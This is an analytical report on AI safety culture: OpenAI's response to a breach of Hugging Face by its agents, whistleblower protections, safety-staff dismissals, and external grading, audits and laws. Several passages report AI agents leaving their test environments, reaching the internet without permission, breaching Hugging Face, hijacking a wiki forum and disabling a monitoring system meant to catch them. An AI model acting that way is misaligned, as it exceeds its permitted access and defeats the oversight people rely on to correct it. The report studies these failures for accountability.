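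These cases make it harder to blame the breach on OpenAI's culture alone, because four companies with quite different boards and policies tested models for dangerous abilities in environments that failed to contain them. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, thought the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. If they are right, that race would be a common cause of these failures, although the companies could also have failed in the same way without unusual hurry if they all underestimated their models.

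### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the breach. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its newest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work and delayed its next model, Astra. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming.

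Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* that outside experts thought the models might have crossed into a risk category in which OpenAI had promised to pause. OpenAI was by then investigating with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. New evidence is a good reason to revise a safety policy, but the timing is awkward because the company is changing the threshold just as one of its models approaches it.

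The breach exposed a gap that OpenAI's old release procedure could not have closed, because the decisions in May, June and July concerned tests of models inside the company, and one of those models would never have reached a launch review. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee did review the investigation and the repairs. Laws may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

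OpenAI's main practical reform is to monitor chains of thought in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Constantin estimates that this requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the breach to improve the monitor. The team in May had given OpenAI more than six weeks' notice.

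The most severe alerts now summon staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule might have saved about five hours on 19 July. Its effect on 27 June is less clear, because the responders identified the cause of that alert and decided to tolerate it. The rule works only if staff do not dismiss a real alert because its cause is familiar.

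OpenAI also promised to centralise its handling of incidents and set out which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also called for a change in the company's culture. The reporting rules directly address the failure in July, but they still depend on someone regarding a strange message between two agents as worth reporting. In June, the people with the authority to raise the alarm did not regard such a message that way.

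### How far the changes had gone by December

Some of these safeguards, including the monitoring requirement and the automatic alerts, were in force when OpenAI described them in August. The company was still developing the protocol for misbehaving models and its tools for shutting down tests company-wide. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Chandra and colleagues tested for *TheoPhysEval* in October, and by November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay was real but short, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough to end it.

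The new monitoring has had two problems. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported on 21 October that the company's agents had interfered with one of the safeguards meant to catch them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the chains of thought of Astra-class models, which the monitors read, had become harder to monitor, and that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that autumn, had been investigating why. If monitoring keeps getting harder, OpenAI could run its monitors on every test and still learn less from them.

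Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR's review of the breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute over why Korbak and two colleagues lost their jobs. Whatever the reason, OpenAI lost people who knew the incident well while it was still acting on the lessons.

OpenAI's progress on openness was mixed. In September, Collins reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026) that the company had kept quiet about another incident involving its agents. Altman later said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can see that Astra is on sale, but they need roughly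 the access Altman described to check whether an engineer who gets an alert at night stops the test.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic at the start of October. After three and a half years there, he was by his account one of the company's longest-serving employees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his statement that its "culture is broken".

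Robinson criticized iterative deployment, though he accepted that OpenAI had thrived this way. He wrote that a method based on learning from failures "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow in scale as the systems become more capable, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wanted companies to run AI laboratories more like nuclear plants, where operators cannot wait for an accident to find out which precaution was missing.

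The argument holds even if OpenAI becomes no more careless. In a hypothetical example, if the company had one serious failure a year and each did twice as much harm as the last, the fifth would do sixteen times as much harm as the first. To keep the yearly harm from growing, OpenAI would have to halve the number of failures every year. Trial and error can be safe as long as the company learns that fast, but Robinson doubted that it would.

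OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That is true, but he was criticising its method of improving after each failure, so the reply does not answer him. OpenAI's usual argument, that it should learn early from small failures, would be a better defence. But it had such failures in May and June, when agents broke rules and did little harm, and it learned too little from them to prevent the breach. This counts against how the company practised its method at least as much as against the method itself.

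A familiar weakness of the comparison with nuclear plants is that AI's failure modes are much less well known. Few people would have thought to prepare for agents recruiting one another on a message board, and a laboratory that stopped a test whenever something odd happened might never finish one.

The objection is weaker here than it seems, because the agents were doing something that staff had already forbidden. A nuclear operator who finds the plant in a forbidden state is expected to make it safe before explaining what happened, and OpenAI could have handled its tests the same way in May. The objection is stronger for behaviour that nobody has thought to forbid. OpenAI's new alerts depend on somebody having decided in advance what counts as severe, so the employee who receives the next warning may again have to decide without a rule whether to interrupt the work.

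## Employees who object: reporting channels, exit contracts and dismissals

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer break its own safety rules, so an employee usually has to report the breach. Employees need to know whom to tell, and they need to be able to do so without losing their jobs, their savings or their chance of working in the field again. Otherwise most will keep quiet, and the breach can go unnoticed outside the company.

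Companies also need to protect their secrets. A developer cannot recall a stolen model, and rivals would pay a great deal for details of a new training method. In autumn 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). But an employee who thinks a new model is hard to monitor may have to explain how it works before anyone believes her warning, and that explanation could disclose a trade secret.

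### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in "profit participation units", which worked much like shares. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries, but could sell them only when the company organised a sale. Employees signed papers on joining that required them to sign a further agreement within 60 days of leaving. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel all their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned.

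In May 2024 Vox reported that the further agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that this non-disparagement clause existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, had refused to sign, although his units were worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested units. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the ban on criticizing it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns.

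A threat can silence people without being carried out, so it is a weak defence that OpenAI never used its power to cancel former employees' units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee holds units worth $1 million and sees a one-in-ten chance that the company would cancel them if she criticised it. Speaking out would cost her $100,000 on average and bring her no personal gain. The secrecy clause made this worse, because people who heard no complaints from former staff could not know that a contract might be the reason.

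Whistleblowers Blog reported that anonymous whistleblowers complained that summer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It also reported that five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI had the same.

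### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several of them signed anonymously. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes it as a call for protection when staff raise concerns inside the company or in public. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

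- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had already earned.
- They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff speak publicly about risks, provided that the staff protected trade secrets.
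- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. Its hotline only partly met the second, because a company-run hotline does not give employees an independent organisation to turn to.

The fourth principle is the hardest for any company to accept. It lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed, and she may be wrong, or angry about something else. If she publishes how a model can be made to help with a biological weapon, nobody can undo the harm. The signatories answered that normal whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Their second principle is probably the best safeguard, because an independent expert body could examine the secret evidence and judge whether the danger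 was real. Few employees would then have a good reason to publish the evidence.

### How a report travels at Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, let any member of staff anonymously report a suspected breach, such as skipping a required safety test, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The company had to record and investigate the report. If the investigation confirmed the breach, the company had to take corrective action in proportion to it and document what it did.

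The board hears promptly of any breach that could create a material risk of catastrophe. The officer reports other substantial cases and any general pattern in regular updates to the directors. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to one or more directors instead. Anthropic also promised to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

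Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses into some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 after Oliver Habryka raised the matter on LessWrong. McCandlish said that the company was removing the clauses and that former employees who had signed them were free to speak about safety.

The procedure is clear, but much depends on the officer, who also helps decide on releases. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may be complaining to the same officer who accepted it. In principle a director should hear that complaint, but someone first has to classify it as being about the officer. Anonymity also protects the engineer less in a small team, where only four or five people could have known what she reported.

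The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. Until Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, an employee could have reported a failure to pause. If the company now misses a goal in its non-binding roadmap, she can still object, but she can't say it broke a commitment.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, and in its Preparedness Framework it tells staff to use that policy if they think the company has violated the framework. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. It had a strong reason to do so after its exit contracts became public.

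Google and Meta have public codes of conduct in which they tell employees to report misconduct and forbid retaliation. These codes are meant for a whole corporation and suit complaints about bribery or harassment, where both sides know what counts as an offence. They are less useful to someone who suspects that a model deliberately did badly on a test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. One of the ways the EU code lists to promote a healthy attitude to risk is to tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year.

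If a company publishes its policy for reporting concerns, employees can quote it to a manager who ignores it. But outsiders can't learn from the policy how many people have used it, or whether those people still work at the company.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

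Most of what outsiders know about the investigation comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Free Press Journal summarises. A September article described the design of Astra, OpenAI's new model, which was said to perform better but show people less of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had reviewed the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically.

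The three replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking to the press and said the article had damaged their own efforts to agree on industry-wide limits for models that are hard to monitor. Each also said they had been given a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports being given | His or her reply |
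|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR during its review of the breach | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for an investigation without precedent |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

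According to Forlini, Korbak says he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

The main disagreement is about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the policies were "being developed in real time" and that people are now guessing what is allowed. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rules that applied in August, which should not require revealing anything about a model.

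The disappearing messages are not conclusive. Many people use that setting for privacy, but it prevents a company that suspects a leak from checking what its staff told an outsider, and it prevents the staff from proving that they said nothing improper. OpenAI had good reason to investigate, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish. But Wang's case, as she describes it, is about an email account and has little to do with the other two, so it is odd that the company has explained all three dismissals in the same general words.

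In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Amber Scorah and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner argue that OpenAI promised to share information with independent evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. The piece is advocacy by people who help AI whistleblowers. The timing is awkward, since two days earlier OpenAI had signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. But a company can promise evaluators access through an agreed procedure without letting each employee decide what to send them. The article is more convincing when it lists incidents that OpenAI disclosed late, because that record weakens the case for believing the company without evidence.

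Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, similarly concludes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and decided how much to explain. The Safety and Security Committee would be a natural body to review the dismissal of safety staff, because its directors depend on those staff for information that executives might leave out.

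### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, but others at OpenAI have said similar things. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish.

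In an earlier, comparable dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, set out in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the real reason was a memo he sent the board about poor security after a serious incident, and he says the company told him he would not have lost his job without it. Google gave a reason similar to OpenAI's when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021, saying she had moved confidential files.

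These cases do not show that either company invented its reasons. Companies often dismiss people for leaks, and we mostly hear about the ones who object. But a breach of confidentiality is an unusually convenient reason to dismiss a safety researcher. Her job is to handle the most sensitive facts about a model and discuss some of them with outsiders, so someone who searches her messages for a mistake has a good chance of finding one. Colleagues who cannot tell whether she was dismissed for carelessness or for being inconvenient to the company will probably avoid anything that looks similar, including contact with outsiders that the company wants them to have.

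Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent him 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. Congress had learned from a newspaper about the two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and the Democrats also complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had left those warnings out.

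### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI company employees who raise objections. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025, with support from both parties.

| | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
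|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; in some cases the public |
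| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, or people in the company who can act |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on what they have done about it, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter. If she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company, which holds the records, has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

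California's SB 53 partly closes the gap that "Right to Warn" criticized, because a danger can qualify even if it breaks no law. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When staff at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules of their tests in May 2026, they would have had little reason to expect 50 deaths. An employee who insisted on stopping the tests would have been right, yet SB 53 might not have protected her. The law mainly protects people who wait until a problem is large, although warnings tend to be more useful before then.

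SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to most of the people a researcher would naturally consult. Korbak and his colleagues probably did the kind of work the law covers, but METR and Greenblatt are neither public authorities nor OpenAI managers. A safety researcher in California may therefore have more legal protection if she takes her concerns to the attorney general than if she discusses them with a reviewer her own company has invited in. A data-centre engineer who happens to notice a dangerous fault may have no protection under these provisions.

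The European rules cover more people but depend more on a breach of the law. They help most where the AI Act requires a company to assess and reduce a serious risk, because neglecting the risk is then illegal. Grassley's bill would protect American employees who report a serious danger even when it breaks no law, and it would stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up that right.

### Whether resigning works

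An employee without a safe reporting channel can still resign and say why. Jan Leike did this in 2024, and it was useful partly because he made a specific complaint about computing power that journalists could investigate.

KFGO reports that an OpenAI researcher left in February 2026, after two years at the company, because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. The same week, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, also resigned that month. His open letter described pressure to set aside what matters most, but it was too general for a director to know which decision to examine.

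Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic in September. He had worked on training models there for only four months, and before that at OpenAI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity to warn the public, and wrote in a post that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), though one person can view a post several times.

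Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that month to pause advanced AI, but it has not become law. The Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Coxon was due to testify in October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

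His resignation brought the subject to politicians' attention, but there is no public sign that it changed what Anthropic trained or released. He may not have needed to resign to speak out, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone while they still worked at Anthropic. That suggests the company tolerates dissent about the general danger, but such warnings reveal no secrets. It would be harder for the company to tolerate an employee saying publicly that a particular model had failed a particular test.

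Resignation also leaves fewer objectors among the people who stay. Suppose ten people review a launch and four of them would ask for a delay. If three of those four resign in protest, only one of the seven remaining reviewers would ask for a delay, and the company chooses the replacements. The person who leaves also loses access to new evidence, so what she knows is soon out of date. Coxon's departure did Anthropic little harm of this kind, but the harm is greater when the head of a safety team leaves.

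If managers ignore an objector who stays, that person may do no good and can make a careless company look responsible. A credible threat to leave has generally achieved more than leaving. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and OpenAI's board took Altman back in 2023 when almost the entire staff threatened to go. In both cases the employees acted together, which made it hard to punish any one of them. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The company would find it much harder to replace that many people than to dismiss three researchers.

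## Judging a company's culture from outside: scores, audits and legal duties

Employees can see how their company treats a warning, but customers, investors and regulators mostly have to judge its culture from published policies, news reports and whatever the company chooses to tell them. Researchers have begun to grade companies on this evidence, and lawmakers have begun to demand that companies disclose more, but a company can still describe a safety culture it doesn't have.

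### How the AI Safety Index makes its grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to internal governance. The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

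No company got more than a C+ overall. In the governance domain, an A means clear, enforceable accountability at every level, and an F means no credible system. Only one of the domain's four indicators concerns a company's legal structure. The other three cover whether its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who spoke up.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Conduct listed in the Index |
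|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | No recent reports of retaliation |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Dismissed an executive who had opposed AI erotica, citing discrimination |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | Complaints of retaliation at Google, one of which a tribunal dismissed |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | Dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
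| xAI | F | 1.0 | Staff leaked documents about a project that used recordings of their faces to train its AI |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No reports |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | F | 0 | No reports |

The written policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score within 0.3 points of one another, yet the companies' grades range from B to C-. Legal structure probably explains some of the difference, since Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company. But reviewers also judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The gap was widest at Meta, which has a reasonable written policy. Meta also obtained a ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

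How a company behaves is more informative than its policies, but this evidence also has problems. Several of the listed incidents have nothing to do with AI safety. A company that punishes someone for reporting an assault may well treat other unwelcome news the same way, but that is only an inference. The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat companies with no reported incidents, since staff might stay silent because they are content or because they are afraid.

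The Future of Life Institute sensibly proposes better evidence of a good reporting culture. Its standard includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The evidence it lists under this heading includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. All nine also scored zero for measuring whether their reporting channels work. Companies could easily publish either kind of figure without revealing anything about their models.

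The Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Small differences between grades also mean little. Anthropic's overall C+ was 0.04 points below a B-, and OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

The graders could not see how OpenAI's staff were treating the warnings they already had. About a week before the Institute stopped collecting evidence, a team at the company noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI told nobody outside, and the Index ranked it first for risk assessment. Six weeks later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers did find a related weakness, which was that outside testing came too late. OpenAI had told the Institute that this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside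 the company, and the Index recommended that it assess the risks of that internal use first.

### Earning 75% for a description

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored only the published frameworks of twelve companies. It used 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for the version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every point from its peers would have scored 54%.

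One criterion is a strong risk culture, which a company can meet by committing to build one or by including parts of one, such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%. Its framework describes making attention to risk part of everyday work for engineers, researchers and product managers, supported by training and open discussion. It also describes interviews in which engineers can mention early signs of trouble that formal tests miss.

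All of this would be valuable if NVIDIA does it, but the researchers did not check. They gave the same document 0% for internal audit, outside audit, a board committee on risk and an executive risk officer. Outsiders could easily confirm whether these exist, but they cannot observe the habit that earned the company its best marks.

The contrast is sharper at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which scored 50% for risk culture, partly because its framework says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, and 75% for encouraging staff to speak up. But the Index's reviewers, who looked beyond the framework, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The SaferAI researchers themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its results.

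They acknowledge that their method will score a careful company too low if it writes little and a careless one too high if it writes well. The criteria also reward a company for having a process, however badly designed. Culture counts for very little in the total. The risk-culture item is a third of the culture mark, which is a tenth of the governance mark, which is a quarter of the whole. A perfect score on it would therefore add about 0.8 percentage points, which seems about right given how little a document can show about risk culture.

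SaferAI disclosed that it had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. That help may have made G42's policy better, but anyone who knows the criteria can write a document to fit them. The AI Safety Index used SaferAI's indicators in its domain on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

Scoring documents works better for tracking changes. One version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model, and the next mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to letting outsiders attack its safeguards, but it had dropped that commitment by August. A weaker promise gives a regulator or a journalist a specific question to ask. It does not prove that the company has become less careful, since the company may have changed only what it publishes.

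### What an auditor could find out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that it will not be enough for companies to publish more, because they have good reasons to keep many details secret and most readers could not interpret those details. They propose that independent experts get secure access to this information, check the company's claims against it, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. These audits would cover the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use.

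The auditors would see how a company trains its models and divides up its computing power, read records of decisions, and interview staff. This would have helped in several disputes at OpenAI. Computing records could have shown how much of the promised 20% of computing power the Superalignment team received. Meeting minutes could show whether the Safety Advisory Group's objections have ever delayed a launch.

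Interviews can test whether a written procedure works. An auditor could ask ten engineers separately who is allowed to stop a test at two in the morning. If they name different people, the procedure will probably fail when someone needs it. The auditor could then ask when somebody last stopped a test, and what happened to that person.

Auditors also have to choose for themselves which records to read. Suppose a company's staff mishandled 40 of its 200 safety alerts last year. An auditor who picks ten alerts at random has about a one-in-ten chance of finding none of the mishandled ones. With thirty alerts, the chance falls below one in a thousand. If the company picks the alerts, even thirty correctly handled ones prove very little.

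Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, where auditors see more secret information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scope of an audit matters as much as the depth of access. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had unusually deep access, but the terms of their review excluded the earlier warnings.

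An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient. The paper therefore recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends new ways of paying for audits and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the firms that audit American public companies. Some of its authors work for organisations that test AI models and might be hired as auditors, so they have an interest in these proposals, but the proposals are reasonable protections against their own possible conflicts.

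Culture is still awkward to audit. The paper treats it as being among the slower-changing things that auditors can examine periodically, with extra reviews after serious incidents. But a company's safety leadership can change quickly. OpenAI's last head of Preparedness held the job for about five months, so an annual audit could have missed his whole tenure.

Confidentiality is also difficult. The paper suggests giving the full report to the board and executives and a shortened one to the public. An engineer who criticises her manager to an auditor might worry more about the executives' copy than the public one. Auditors could report patterns without naming anyone, though that would protect her less in a small team.

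### What the law requires

A company can refuse an audit unless a customer or a law requires one. Several governments have begun to set requirements, but these mostly cover documents and reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the European, Californian and New York rules and finds that they are converging on published safety frameworks and fast reporting of incidents.

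| Requirement | What it asks of developers | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a healthy risk culture, and reports of the gravest incidents within two to five days | Partly, but it may miss a model that the company never releases |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, the framework must cover it |
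| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | At least in part, since the framework must cover loss of control, which can happen before release |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year | It depends on how far auditors may look beyond released models |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Work with outside evaluators, among other promises | Only if companies show evaluators their unreleased models |

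The EU code is the only one of these that explicitly calls for a healthy risk culture. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Some of the signs of a healthy culture that the code lists are easy to produce, such as a whistleblower policy published on the developer's website. Others are harder to fake, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. A regulator would learn much more from the survey results than from the policy.

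California's law is stricter about developers' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company that expected to gain from launching a month early, though the bad publicity might.

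Incident-reporting laws apply only after something has gone badly wrong, so they reveal little about how a company treats small failures, such as the rule-breaking that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Requiring a report of every such failure would overwhelm the regulator. A law could instead require the company to keep its own record of them, which an auditor could read later.

Illinois may come closest to this. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could learn a good deal about a developer's culture if they are allowed to interview staff and choose which decisions to examine, but they will learn little if they check only that a framework exists and that the required people signed the forms.

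The White House accord requires less. Its promises are only "morally binding", and it carries no penalty of its own. One promise is to work with outside evaluators, but OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed two days after signing still disagree about what staff were allowed to tell such evaluators. A promise to cooperate is worth more when the company also publishes what evaluators may see and whom they may talk to.

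### Box-ticking and competition

Many safety specialists worry that legal duties turn culture into box-ticking, in which staff care only about producing the required documents. California's SB 53 shows how this could happen, because fining a company for breaking its own promises gives its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". Most frameworks already use such wording about decisions to pause. The law probably didn't cause all of it, since xAI had changed "will" to "may" in several places by August 2025, the month before California's governor signed the bill.

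Audits can have the same problem. At the time of SaferAI's study, Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. A company could hold every required meeting, ignore everything said there, and still pass such a review. Brundage and colleagues name this as one of the main dangers for their own proposal.

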